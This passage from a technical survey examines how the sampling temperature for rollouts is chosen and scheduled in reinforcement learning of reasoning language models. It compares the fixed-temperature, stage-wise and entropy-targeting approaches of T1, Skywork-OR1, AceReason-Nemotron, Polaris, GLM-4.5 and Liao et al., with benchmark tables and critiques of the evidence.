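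A trainer can remove the mismatch by restricting its own softmax to the tokens the sampler kept at each position, but the engine must store the identifiers of those tokens for every position in every rollout. The old and current policies then cover the same tokens, the ratio starts at exactly 1, and the excluded logits receive no gradient from that position. Sampling from the full vocabulary during training avoids both the mismatch and the storage, but it leaves temperature as the only control on implausible tokens in the rollouts.

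## Training at one fixed temperature: T1, Skywork-OR1 and AceReason-Nemotron 1.1

The simplest recipe is to choose one temperature before training and keep it fixed. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) describes τ = 1.0 as the default in most RLVR work. In 2025, three teams compared 1.0 with other values and got their best results at 1.2 for T1, 1.0 for Skywork-OR1 and 0.85 for AceReason-Nemotron 1.1.

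Each team tested all the runs in its comparison with the same decoding settings. This matters because accuracy depends on the temperature used in testing. Before reinforcement learning, AceReason's model scored 48.4% on the AIME 2025 competition problems at a temperature of 0.6 and 45.4% at 1.0, so testing each run at its own training temperature would have put the hotter runs about three points behind from the start.

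### Sampling above 1

In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) started from the open models GLM-4-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They first fine-tuned each model on worked solutions that include failed attempts, corrections and checks. For reinforcement learning they used 30,000 mathematics problems, keeping only those with a success rate above zero and below 30% over 16 attempts.

They sample at a high temperature because a model is often already able to produce a good line of reasoning but rarely does, so training has to search widely to find it. For the same reason, they generate 64 rollouts per prompt, which also makes the high temperature much safer. Suppose a higher temperature cuts the success rate on a hard prompt from 5% to 2%. With eight rollouts, the chance of at least one correct answer falls from 34% to 15%. With 64, it falls from 96% to 73%, so most such prompts still produce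 an update.

Hou and colleagues compared temperatures on the 14-billion-parameter model, with top-p set to 0.95 in every run. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH500 (500 competition-style problems), AIME 2024 and 500 problems from the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH.

| Training temperature | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Omni-MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 10.3 | 28.5 |
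| 0.9 | 78.2 | 19.1 | 32.0 |
| 1.1 | 84.6 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| 1.2 | 86.4 | 29.3 | 38.6 |
| 1.3 | 84.6 | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| 1.2 with min-p 0.05 | 78.8 | 11.5 | 31.6 |

Higher training temperatures gave better final scores up to 1.2, and 1.3 was worse than 1.2 on all three benchmarks. The order of 1.1 and 1.2 is less certain, because a score of 85% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Hou and colleagues say they tested every benchmark with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but they also average 32 runs on AIME, which is useful only if the output varies between runs. They give no entropy curves, so the comparison can't show whether the better runs also kept more entropy.

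The poor result at 0.9 may reflect unstable training more than a failure to find new solutions. Hou and colleagues write that runs at 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. They suggest that once a model starts to repeat itself or write nonsense, a low temperature makes it unlikely to sample anything coherent, so training has no good answers to correct it with. This doesn't always happen, since the other two teams trained at both 0.6 and 1.0 and neither reports such a collapse. Both started from models fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, which may have made their text more stable.

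Sampling at a high temperature produces more variety but also more bad text, which T1 limits with a penalty. A response gets a reward of −1 if it repeats itself, exceeds the length limit, mixes languages or contains garbled characters. Hou and colleagues also filter by perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a model), because the policy sometimes wrote fluent text that made no sense. Entropy rose sharply when this happened, so high entropy does not always indicate useful exploration. In a run without the penalty, by step 120, 16.3% of responses were too long and accuracy on MATH500 had dropped to 76.4%. With the penalty, the figures were 1.6% and 81.2%.

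Top-p also removes part of the tail that a higher temperature enlarges. In the three-token example, sampling at τ = 1.2 with top-p at 0.95 excludes the third token and has an entropy of 0.38 nats. Sampling from all three tokens at τ = 1 gives almost the same entropy, 0.36 nats. The best temperature for T1 therefore doesn't apply to a trainer that samples from the whole vocabulary, where τ = 1.2 makes sampling considerably more random.

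Min-p sampling made repetition worse here, and the model changed little from its starting point. The method drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, and was meant to make high temperatures safer.

### A comparison with an entropy floor

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that too low a temperature fills a group with nearly identical responses, so the update concentrates on the few tokens that keep recurring. Too high a temperature produces groups in which every answer is wrong.

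He and colleagues compared training temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 on an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems and groups of 16 rollouts. They tested both runs on AIME 2025 at a temperature of 0.6, with eight answers per problem. The run trained at 0.6 learned more slowly. According to them, the higher temperature lowers accuracy somewhat in the first steps but leads to larger gains in the end. They show the comparison as curves without final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to estimate.

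Skywork-OR1 reports that at a temperature of 0.6, entropy either started extremely low or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps. In the temperature comparison, however, a controller kept entropy at around 0.2. It applies an entropy bonus whenever entropy is at or below 0.2, and raises the bonus's coefficient by 0.005 per step while entropy stays below that level. The higher-temperature run started with more entropy but did not keep much more of it, so higher entropy at the end can't alone explain its advantage.

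The controller makes the comparison harder to interpret. Both runs started from the same model but at different entropies, which suggests that He and colleagues measured entropy at the sampling temperature. If they did, the colder run would need a flatter policy to meet the floor of 0.2. The three-token policy, for example, has 0.36 nats at τ = 1 but only 0.11 at τ = 0.6, so it would have to become much flatter to reach 0.2 at the lower temperature. The colder run would then need a stronger entropy bonus, and He and colleagues suspect that this bonus raises the probability of many unintended tokens. Part of the colder run's deficit may therefore come from the bonus and not from its narrower rollouts.

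Skywork-OR1's experiments on reusing rollouts show that a temperature of 1.0 doesn't prevent entropy collapse. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, trained at that temperature without the entropy controller. With one weight update per batch of rollouts, entropy declined gradually and accuracy improved steadily. With two or four updates, entropy dropped to very small values within a few steps and accuracy stopped improving consistently. The result was the same whether the extra updates came from splitting the batch or from going through it several times. Increasing the batch from 64 prompts to 256 didn't prevent the collapse, and the number of responses sampled per prompt hardly affected entropy.

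Temperature therefore sets the entropy at the start of a run, while the number of updates per batch strongly affects how fast that entropy falls. The comparison of 0.6 and 1.0 used two updates per batch of 64 prompts, a configuration in which the 7-billion-parameter model's entropy collapsed. Training with only one update per batch might benefit less from a higher temperature, because there is less entropy collapse to delay.

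### Choosing the temperature by its entropy

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested temperature without these complications. Their version of GRPO makes one update per batch and has no entropy bonus or KL penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 2.2 million solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it in stages with increasing limits on response length. They compared temperatures in the stage with a 16,000-token limit, which used only mathematics problems.

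They tested every run at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and averaged accuracy over 64 answers per problem on AIME and eight on LiveCodeBench (LCB), a coding benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent and entropy measured at each run's own sampling temperature.

| Training temperature | Entropy at start | Later entropy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LCB v5 | LCB v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 0.15 | below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
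| 0.85 | about 0.26 | about 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | about 0.40 | about 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

The run at 0.6 was the worst on every benchmark, by more than four points on AIME 2025. The evidence for choosing 0.85 over 1.0 is weaker. The two are level on AIME 2025 and 2.3 points apart on AIME 2024, where Liu and colleagues estimate that random sampling of answers alone gives each score a standard deviation of 0.7. Scores also vary between training runs. The scores at 1.0 are identical to those of a run in a separate experiment on the length of the previous stage, so they probably come from the same run. Two other runs in that experiment, with a longer previous stage, scored 66.3% and 66.1% on AIME 2024, little more than a point below the run at 0.85.

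The hottest run started with the most entropy but ended with much less than the run at 0.85. Measuring both at the same temperature would widen the gap, because the 0.85 run's value of 0.38 was recorded at the lower temperature and entropy rises with τ. A hotter sampler therefore doesn't necessarily preserve more entropy, even when nothing else in the loss interferes.

Early in training, rewards at a temperature of 1.0 were 3–4% below those at 0.85, and Liu and colleagues conjecture that these low rewards drove the policy towards exploitation. Under the covariance formula of Cui and colleagues, this could happen if hotter rollouts fail more often because of an unlikely token. Penalising those failures would take probability away from unlikely tokens and sharpen the distribution.

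From these and other trials, Liu and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that τ should keep the temperature-adjusted entropy, which is the average entropy of the tempered distribution, around 0.3. Applying the rule takes only a small batch of rollouts at a few temperatures before training. Interpolating between the starting entropies in the table gives 0.3 at a temperature of about 0.9.

An entropy value transfers between models better than a temperature because the effect of τ depends on the size of the logits. Suppose one model's logits are 1.5 times as large as another's. The first model at τ = 1.5 then has the same tempered distribution as the second at τ = 1. Training both at τ = 1 would give the first much less varied rollouts. Matching their entropy gives the right temperature for each, even if the factor of 1.5 is unknown.

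*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the trained model had an entropy of 0.22 at a temperature of 0.6. Raising its temperature to 0.9 increased its entropy to 0.47, roughly the same as the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. A team that copies a temperature from a published recipe but starts from a model with more prior training may therefore sample from a much narrower distribution than the original run did.

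The rule has several limitations. Entropy depends on the problems as well as the model. At the same temperature of 0.6, the trained model in that comparison had an entropy of 0.33 on MATH500. Average entropy also doesn't show where the model is uncertain. A model that is unsure at a few important decisions can have the same average as one that is slightly unsure about every word. Choosing τ at the start also does not keep entropy at 0.3, since it rose from 0.26 to 0.38 in the run at τ = 0.85. The published evidence for 0.3 comes from three runs of one 7-billion-parameter model, so it is a reasonable starting point for similar models but not a value to rely on for others.

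### Later comparisons of fixed temperatures

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) later supported the case against low rollout temperatures. It compares 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for training an 8-billion-parameter model on coding problems. The lower temperatures gave steadier entropy but worse coding performance, so steady entropy alone is a poor basis for choosing a temperature. High temperatures, however, risked entropy explosion, in which entropy rises out of control.

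*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), also on coding models, reports that when the temperature stays fixed, output diversity declines during training and runs at different temperatures converge towards a similar level. Training fails if a low temperature starts the model below that level. The rescaling argument in the previous section would predict this convergence, although the curves of Liu and colleagues crossed instead. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* gives two remedies. One is to set a constant temperature according to the measured diversity of the outputs, which is similar to the 0.3 rule. The other is to raise the temperature in stages, as the Polaris recipe does after testing several starting temperatures.

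Raising the temperature above the usual range seems to help larger models little. In *TGRL* (2026), raising GRPO's single temperature to the higher of two settings, 1.2 by default, improved average accuracy by only 0.5% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.1% for a 32-billion-parameter one. By contrast, going from 0.9 to 1.2 in T1 added ten points on AIME 2024. But collapse may have damaged T1's lower-temperature run, and comparing two runs that did not collapse better shows how much a higher temperature can help.

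A single temperature also has to serve every prompt, though a trained model's success rate can vary widely between prompts. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made 128 attempts at each task in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The base version of Gemma-4-31B, given a simple prompt and tool interface, solved 87.6% of the tasks in some attempts but not all. For the post-trained version, this share was 30.0%, while the share of tasks it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%. Both are public models with undisclosed training recipes, so the change can't be attributed to their rollout temperature, but it does mean that one average entropy can hide large differences between prompts. When Oh and colleagues raised the temperature for hard prompts and lowered it for easy ones in two multi-turn environments, the model solved more tasks than with a fixed temperature,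 in both single and repeated attempts.

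## Raising the temperature between stages: Polaris and GLM-4.5

A temperature chosen before training suits the initial model, but training makes the model more certain. Under the matched ratio, the policy can also cancel a constant temperature entirely by scaling up its logits. One response is to pause training at intervals, measure the model again and choose a higher temperature for the next stage. *POLARIS* (An, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for this, which the developers of GLM-4.5 adapted within months.

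An and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, ByteDance Seed and Fudan University developed Polaris to improve small models that already reasoned well, mainly Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They trained with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt. Because open-source projects usually leave top-p and top-k off, they focused on temperature.

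### Three temperature zones

Before training, An and colleagues have the model answer test problems at a range of temperatures. At each temperature, they record accuracy, averaged over 32 answers per problem, and the distinct 4-gram ratio, which is the number of different four-word sequences in the outputs divided by the total number of four-word sequences. The ratio would be 1 if no sequence recurred, and 1/32, or about 0.03, if the 32 answers were copies of a single text with no internal repetition.

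Diversity rose with temperature in every model they tested, though at any given temperature the Qwen3 models produced fewer distinct sequences than the DeepSeek-distilled ones. Accuracy rose at first, levelled off and then fell. An and colleagues divide the range into three zones, with these boundaries for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024:

| Zone | Temperature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust generation | 0.6–1.4 | Highest and stable |
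| Controlled exploration | 1.4–1.55 | Slightly lower, with more varied answers |
| Performance collapse | Above 1.55 | Falls steeply up to 1.7, the end of the range shown |

A rough calculation shows why performance can stay flat over a wide range of temperatures and then collapse. Suppose that a response has 20,000 tokens, that a single nonsense token ruins it, and that each nonsense token has a probability of 10⁻¹² at τ = 1. Sampling at temperature τ raises that probability roughly to the power 1/τ, so it grows about sevenfold between τ = 1.4 and τ = 1.55 and about 33-fold between 1.4 and 1.7. If 90% of responses contain no nonsense tokens at 1.4, then more than 99% contain none at 1.2, 49% at 1.55, and 3% at 1.7. Real models can often recover from an odd token, so only the shape of this curve is realistic.

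The boundaries depend on the model. *Seed's Open-Source RL Recipe Makes 4B Model Rival 235B on Math Reasoning* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes a temperature of 1.0 as much too high for the DeepSeek-distilled models and a little too low for Qwen3.

The temperature at which accuracy starts to slip is harder to locate than the one at which it drops sharply, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Liu and colleagues estimated the sampling noise with 64 answers per problem. Their estimate implies a standard deviation of about 1.0 point with 32 answers per problem and about 1.4 points for the difference between two temperatures, so a one-point drop could easily be noise.

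*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) sampled 64 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Before reinforcement learning, higher temperatures lowered the success rate on easy problems and slightly raised it on hard ones. These opposite changes could keep average accuracy flat across the robust zone while the number of mixed groups, which GRPO needs, changes substantially.

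### Choosing the starting temperature

An and colleagues start training at the temperature where accuracy begins to fall, because it gives the most diverse rollouts with almost no loss of accuracy. That temperature is 1.4 for Qwen3-4B and 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model. For ordinary use, developers usually recommend a temperature in the robust zone, where rollouts vary less. For Qwen3-4B they recommend 0.6, at the lower edge of that zone.

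An and colleagues compared this choice with starting Qwen3-4B at 0.6 and at 1.0. Both lower settings did worse, and they conclude that such temperatures stop the model from finding better solutions. They show curves but no final scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The direction agrees with the studies of fixed temperatures, in which 0.6 and 0.9 were the worst settings. Differences in effective step size may explain part of the advantage. By the earlier calculation for the matched ratio with AdamW, a run at 0.6 takes steps about 2.3 times as large as those of a run at 1.4.

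T1 made a high temperature safer by using 64 rollouts per prompt. Polaris uses only eight and instead keeps a correct answer from an earlier pass through the data. When all eight new rollouts for a prompt fail, the trainer replaces one of them with the stored answer. It also replaces prompts whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong with copies of prompts that had mixed results. Both techniques reduce the drawbacks of sampling at a high temperature, so a team that copies only the temperature of 1.4 may get worse results than Polaris did.

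### Resetting the temperature after each stage

Polaris trains in three stages. At the end of a stage, the trainer loads the latest checkpoint, generates answers at several candidate temperatures and computes the diversity score at each. The next stage uses the temperature that brings diversity back to its earlier level. ByteDance Seed specifies the target as the score at the start of stage 1, and gives 60 as an example. If the checkpoint scored 56 at the old temperature of 1.4, 60 at 1.45 and 64 at 1.5, the trainer would choose 1.45.

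The spacing of the candidates depends on how much entropy the last stage used up. An and colleagues recommend intervals of 0.05 after a small fall and wider ones after a large fall. The instructions in HKU NLP Group and Bytedance Seed's *POLARIS* (2025), the project's code repository, have the user search from 1.4 to 1.6 in steps of 0.05 after the first stage of Qwen3-4B. They add that repeating the search on one's own checkpoint is better than copying the published values, which were:

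| Training stage | τ for the 4B model | τ for the 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Second | 1.45 | 1.0 |
| Third | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The 7B schedule raises the temperature much more than the 4B schedule, from 0.7 to 1.1 compared with 1.4 to 1.5. If these increases exactly offset a uniform growth of the logits, the logits grew by 57% in the 7B model and 7% in the 4B model over the first two stages. For the unchanged three-token policy, the 7B increase raises entropy from 0.17 to 0.42 nats, and the 4B increase raises it from 0.57 to 0.61. The 4B schedule is therefore close to a constant temperature, and all three of its values lie in the exploration zone that An and colleagues measured before training.

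The 7B schedule works only if the zones move during training. ByteDance Seed considers its second value, 1.0, much too high for the DeepSeek-distilled models before training. An and colleagues found that after 800 steps of reinforcement learning, the robust and exploration zones had both shifted to higher temperatures. Growing logits would have this effect. If every logit grows by 10%, the curve of accuracy against temperature stretches by 10%, and an exploration zone of 1.4–1.55 becomes 1.54–1.71. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* provides independent support, reporting that after GRPO, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had nearly the same success rates at every temperature up to 1.2.

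Diversity still falls within each stage. An and colleagues ran the 4B model for 700 steps with only two resets, so its diversity should start each stage at the target and then decline. Shorter stages would keep diversity closer to the target but would need more searches, each of which requires new rollouts at every candidate temperature.

### How strong the evidence is

An and colleagues tested the schedule by training a comparison model at one temperature throughout. The run with rising temperatures performed better and produced longer responses. They again show the results as curves without giving numerical scores.

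Temperature is one of three settings that change between stages. The limit on response length also rises, from 40,000 tokens to 48,000 and then 52,000 for the 4B model, and the trainer removes prompts on which the model's success rate has passed 90%. An and colleagues say only that the comparison run kept the same temperature throughout. If it also had the same length limits and filtering, the difference in results is due to temperature. It would still be hard to tell whether the higher temperature helped by uncovering new solutions or by encouraging longer answers, which can raise accuracy by themselves.

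The limit on response length has large effects in this setting. ByteDance Seed reports that Qwen3-4B got sharply worse when training began with a limit of 24,000 tokens, even though fewer than 15% of its responses reached the limit. Raising the limit to 40,000 later did not reverse the decline, but the model improved steadily when training began at 40,000.

The 4B model's final scores are weak evidence about the effect of the temperature schedule, because they also reflect selected training data, longer responses and YaRN, which adjusts the model's position encoding at test time so that it can handle longer texts. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 81.2% on AIME 2024 and from 65.6% to 79.4% on AIME 2025. YaRN alone raised accuracy on responses of more than 32,000 tokens from 26% to over 50%.

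A comparison with Skywork-OR1 suggests that the schedule's own contribution may be modest. He and colleagues preferred a fixed temperature of 1.0 and also started from models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. In the Polaris team's tests, the 7B models scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Polaris-7B-Preview | Skywork-OR1-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 69.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
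| Minerva Math | 40.2 | 40.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | 65.4 | 63.2 |
| AMC23 | 89.0 | 85.3 |

The comparison is not controlled, because the two projects used different data and different amounts of training. But if the temperature schedule were essential for 7B models of this kind, the gap should have been wider. Skywork-OR1 also shows that training from such a model at a temperature of 1.0 can work, even if the model is initially most accurate at a lower temperature.

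### What the diversity score measures

The distinct 4-gram ratio measures variety of wording, which is only loosely related to variety of method. Suppose sampling at a higher temperature replaces one word in 50 with a synonym. Since each word belongs to four overlapping sequences, about 8% of the 4-grams change, even though the argument is the same. Conversely, two solutions that share a long set-up and differ only at the decisive step have almost the same 4-grams.

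Nonsense also raises the diversity score, because a random string of words is nearly always unique. The starting rule guards against this by taking accuracy into account. The reset rule matches only diversity, so if no lower temperature restores the old score, the search can choose one high enough that accuracy collapses. The published schedules rose slowly enough to avoid this. A cautious user would also measure accuracy during the search, since the answers have already been generated.

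Response length also distorts the measure. Longer responses tend to repeat stock phrases such as "let me check this again" more often, so the ratio tends to fall as responses grow, even if the model considers just as many approaches. Responses get longer during Polaris training, so its reset rule may raise the temperature partly for that reason. Computing the ratio on the same number of words from each response, and on the same prompts every time, would remove most of this effect.

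### Decoding the trained model

Users of the finished model also need a higher temperature. An and colleagues test Polaris-4B at 1.4, with top-k set to 20, instead of the 0.6 recommended for Qwen3. They advise against sampling above the temperature used in training.

This is because the matched ratio optimises the model's distribution at the training temperature. If training at τ = 1.4 leaves the three tokens with tempered probabilities of 0.900, 0.090 and 0.010, decoding at 0.6 raises the first to 0.995, so the user gets a far more deterministic model than the one rewarded in training. Anyone who swaps Polaris-4B into a pipeline built for Qwen3 and keeps the old temperature is running it well below the range its developers recommend.

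Testing the two models at different temperatures probably doesn't exaggerate the improvement much. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 was stable from 0.6 to 1.4, so the higher temperature would not have raised its score much. Polaris was also allowed longer responses, up to 90,000 tokens, which is a more serious difference between the tests.

### Polaris V2

An, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the rising schedule in *POLARIS V2*. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507, a later version of the same model, at 1.2 in the first stage and 1.3 in the second. They recommend decoding at 1.2 to 1.35, so the upper end now slightly exceeds the highest training temperature.

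However, An and colleagues also report evidence against relying on temperature. The training reward and validation score both stopped rising after about 300 steps, and the team saw no obvious gains from raising the sampling temperature, adding an entropy term to the loss or removing easy problems. They publish no scores for these attempts, and the sampling temperature was already high, so raising a temperature that is too low could still help.

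Progress resumed when An and colleagues selected training problems by how much their correct and incorrect solutions have in common. V2's model underlines its important intermediate results, so a simple program can extract them and compare solutions. Entropy collapsed when they trained on problems whose correct and incorrect solutions share few of these results, but when the solutions share many, entropy fell gradually and learning continued.

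They attribute this to how GRPO assigns credit. When a correct and an incorrect solution share their first steps, the positive and negative advantages on those steps roughly cancel, so the update falls mainly on the step where the solutions diverge. When the solutions share no steps, the update rewards every token of the correct one and penalises every token of the incorrect one, without isolating the error.

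| Training of the 4B model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 86.5 | 84.3 | 72.4 |
| With partial credit for intermediate results | 88.0 | 85.6 | 76.1 |
| With the low-overlap problems also removed | 91.8 | 89.5 | 80.0 |

HMMT is another mathematics competition. Removing the low-overlap problems and training for roughly 200 more steps added almost four points on each benchmark. If this extra training was the second stage, it also used a temperature of 1.3 instead of 1.2, so some of the gain may have come from the higher temperature.

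V2's account implies that more varied rollouts are not always better. A higher temperature makes solutions diverge earlier. In the three-token example, two rollouts make the same choice at a position with probability 0.82 at τ = 1 and 0.68 at τ = 1.4. The chance that they agree at all ten of ten such positions falls from 13% to 2%. Token agreement is only a crude proxy for shared intermediate results, but the calculation shows how raising the temperature could increase variety while making it harder for GRPO to find the step that mattered.

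The partial credit may also reduce the need to sample at a high temperature. A wrong answer in V2 earns up to 0.5 if it contains intermediate results from known correct solutions. Eight failed rollouts can then have different rewards, and therefore nonzero advantages, so a hard prompt can produce an update even when no rollout is correct.

### GLM-4.5's rule

*GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a language model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University with 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The model is far larger than those in most studies of temperature. Its developers trained it for reasoning using GRPO without a KL penalty. Like the Polaris team, they argue that a fixed temperature often leaves too little exploration late in training.

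*GLM-4.5* treats the policy as having converged when the average reward of the rollouts levels off, and then raises the temperature. To choose the new temperature, the model is periodically tested on held-out problems at a range of temperatures. The next phase of training uses the highest temperature at which performance is no more than 1% below the current best. *GLM-4.5* cites Polaris for this check, which amounts to reapplying Polaris's rule for choosing the starting temperature at every plateau.

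| | Polaris | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When τ changes | At the end of a training stage | When average reward levels off |
| How the trainer picks the new τ | Diversity returns to its earlier level | Highest τ that passes the accuracy check |
| Safeguard | Small steps after a small fall in entropy | At most a 1% loss on held-out problems |
| Published temperatures | Yes | No |
| Published comparison with a constant τ | Curves | None |

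If training only scales up the logits, the diversity and accuracy curves stretch by the same factor, so both rules lead to the same kind of correction. They differ when training also changes the shape of the distribution. Suppose that after a stage, accuracy stays level up to a temperature of 1.6, while diversity matches its earlier score at 1.45. Polaris's rule would give 1.45, and GLM-4.5's would give 1.6 or higher. The flat accuracy curves in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* suggest that this case may be common, and that GLM-4.5's rule could then raise the temperature close to the point where accuracy collapses. If instead accuracy collapsed above 1.55 and diversity recovered only at 1.7, GLM-4.5's check would limit the temperature to about 1.55, whereas matching diversity alone would raise it to 1.7.

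Applying the 1% limit reliably requires a large validation set. For a model that is right 70% of the time, up to about 17,000 answers at each temperature may be needed to reduce the standard error of the difference between two accuracies to half a percentage point. With the 960 answers that Polaris collects on AIME 2024, a true loss of two points could often appear as a loss of less than one. The rule also selects the highest temperature that passes, so one lucky score at a high temperature is enough for it to be chosen.

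A plateau in reward is also an ambiguous trigger for raising the temperature. The rollouts may have become too alike, in which case a higher temperature could help, but the remaining problems may instead all be too easy or too hard. GLM-4.5's developers demonstrated the second case on a smaller experimental model. When they switched to problems that the model failed in all of eight attempts but solved at least once in 512, its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising, while a run that stayed with moderately hard problems levelled off. A change in the data also ended V2's plateau, after a higher temperature had failed to do so.

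Raising τ normally lowers the average reward at first because more rollouts go wrong. As the policy adapts, the reward recovers and levels off again, which triggers another increase in τ. This cycle could raise the temperature indefinitely without the accuracy check. The check still lets the temperature rise as the policy's logits grow, but only as fast as the range of safe temperatures expands.

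GLM-4.5's design is cleaner than that of Polaris in one respect, because the length limit doesn't change when the temperature does. Its developers compared training at a limit of 64,000 tokens from the start with raising the limit in stages, again on the smaller model. They chose the single limit because the staged run lost accuracy early and never fully recovered. This design would have allowed a good test of the temperature rule, but *GLM-4.5* includes no such experiment. It adds only weak evidence to the Polaris results, which is that a large laboratory chose the idea for a major model.

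### Later GLM models

*GLM-5* (2026) describes its reinforcement learning for reasoning in detail but does not give a rollout temperature or mention the earlier rule. It specifies GRPO with 32 rollouts per prompt, clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.28, and fully on-policy training. It also uses a filter called IcePop, which compares each token's probability in the trainer with its probability in the inference engine and discards the token if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2.

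A team that combines that filter with high-temperature rollouts has to apply the temperature in the trainer too. Otherwise, at τ = 1.4, the third token in the example would have a ratio of 0.31, and the filter would discard it every time. The filter would then remove the rare choices that the higher temperature was supposed to add.

A loss of entropy in GLM-5's training required a different remedy. The model uses sparse attention, which selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each token. With some fast but non-deterministic implementations of this selection, entropy dropped sharply and performance collapsed after only a few steps of reinforcement learning. A slower, deterministic operation fixed the problem. A rule that raises the temperature when diversity falls could have hidden such a fault for a while without fixing it.

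*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2's specific training methods as undisclosed. The *GLM-5.3* model card still refers readers to *GLM-5* as its technical report and gives a temperature of 1.0 only for evaluation. It is therefore unknown whether the GLM developers still raise the rollout temperature when rewards level off.

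## Holding entropy at a target, then lowering it: Liao et al. and Kimi K2

Polaris and GLM-4.5 change the temperature only a few times in a run, so rollouts can grow more alike between changes. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, adjust it after every training step. They take the average entropy of the first batch as a target and use a formula to steer entropy back whenever it drifts:

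τ_next = τ · (1 + τ·ln α / (ln V + ln ln V))

Here α is the target entropy divided by the current entropy, and V is the vocabulary size. When entropy is on target, α is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the temperature doesn't change. The temperature rises when entropy is too low and falls when it is too high. The published stage-wise schedules only raise the temperature, so they can't counter an entropy explosion if sampling at a high temperature causes one. *Nemotron-Cascade* identifies a promising direction in training methods that keep the benefits of high-temperature sampling while holding entropy steady, and this rule is a simple attempt at such a method.

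Liao and colleagues define entropy on the tempered distribution, so their rule keeps the variety of the samples steady while the policy's entropy at τ = 1 can keep falling. The temperature kept rising in their runs, so the policy's distribution at τ = 1 must have kept getting sharper.

### Deriving the rule

The derivation looks at a single position in a response. Liao and colleagues assume that one token dominates and that the other N − 1 tokens all have the same logit, lower than the top one by a gap Δ. Write x for Δ/τ. Each of the other tokens then has probability e^(−x)/Z, where Z = 1 + (N − 1)·e^(−x). When entropy is low, the top token has a probability close to 1, so Z is also close to 1 and the top token adds almost nothing to the entropy. This leaves

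H ≈ (N − 1)·x·e^(−x)

Now suppose that a change of temperature moves x to x + d. Dividing the new entropy by the old one gives

α = e^(−d) · (x + d)/x

Equation 8 in the paper's appendix has e^d here, which is a sign error. The next step uses the correct sign, so the final rule is unaffected.

One training step usually changes entropy very little, so d is small. Liao and colleagues therefore treat (x + d)/x as 1, which gives d ≈ −ln α. Because x is inversely proportional to τ,

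τ_next/τ = x/(x − ln α) ≈ 1 + ln α/x = 1 + τ·ln α/Δ

Estimating Δ from the logits would require the trainer to process a very large matrix at every step, so Liao and colleagues replace Δ with a constant. At τ = 1, taking logarithms of the entropy formula gives Δ ≈ ln N + ln Δ − ln H. They drop ln H because it is small and replace the Δ inside the logarithm with ln N, which gives Δ ≈ ln N + ln ln N. Writing V for N gives the rule.

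With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, ln V is 11.93 and ln ln V is 2.48, so the denominator is 14.41. If entropy has dropped to half its target, ln α is 0.693, and τ rises from 1 to 1 + 0.693/14.41 ≈ 1.048.

### When the approximation fails

This answer is nearly exact for a distribution with one dominant token and 151,935 equally likely alternatives. Doubling its entropy from 0.3 to 0.6 nats requires a temperature of about 1.05. The alternatives' logits are about 16 below the top token's, so raising the temperature by 5% roughly doubles their probability.

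A language model's next-token distribution seldom looks like this, because a few plausible tokens usually hold most of the remaining probability. In the three-token example, the second token is only 2.3 logits below the first. Raising τ from 1 to 1.048 increases entropy from 0.36 to 0.39 nats, and doubling the entropy would take a τ of about 1.8.

Measurements on real models disagree with the formula by a similar margin. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the trained model's entropy rose from 0.22 to 0.47 when the temperature increased from 0.6 to 0.9. According to the formula, a temperature of 0.62 should have been enough to reach 0.47. AceReason's starting entropies follow nearly the same curve. In both models, entropy grew roughly with the square of the temperature, whereas the formula implies about the 14th power near τ = 1.

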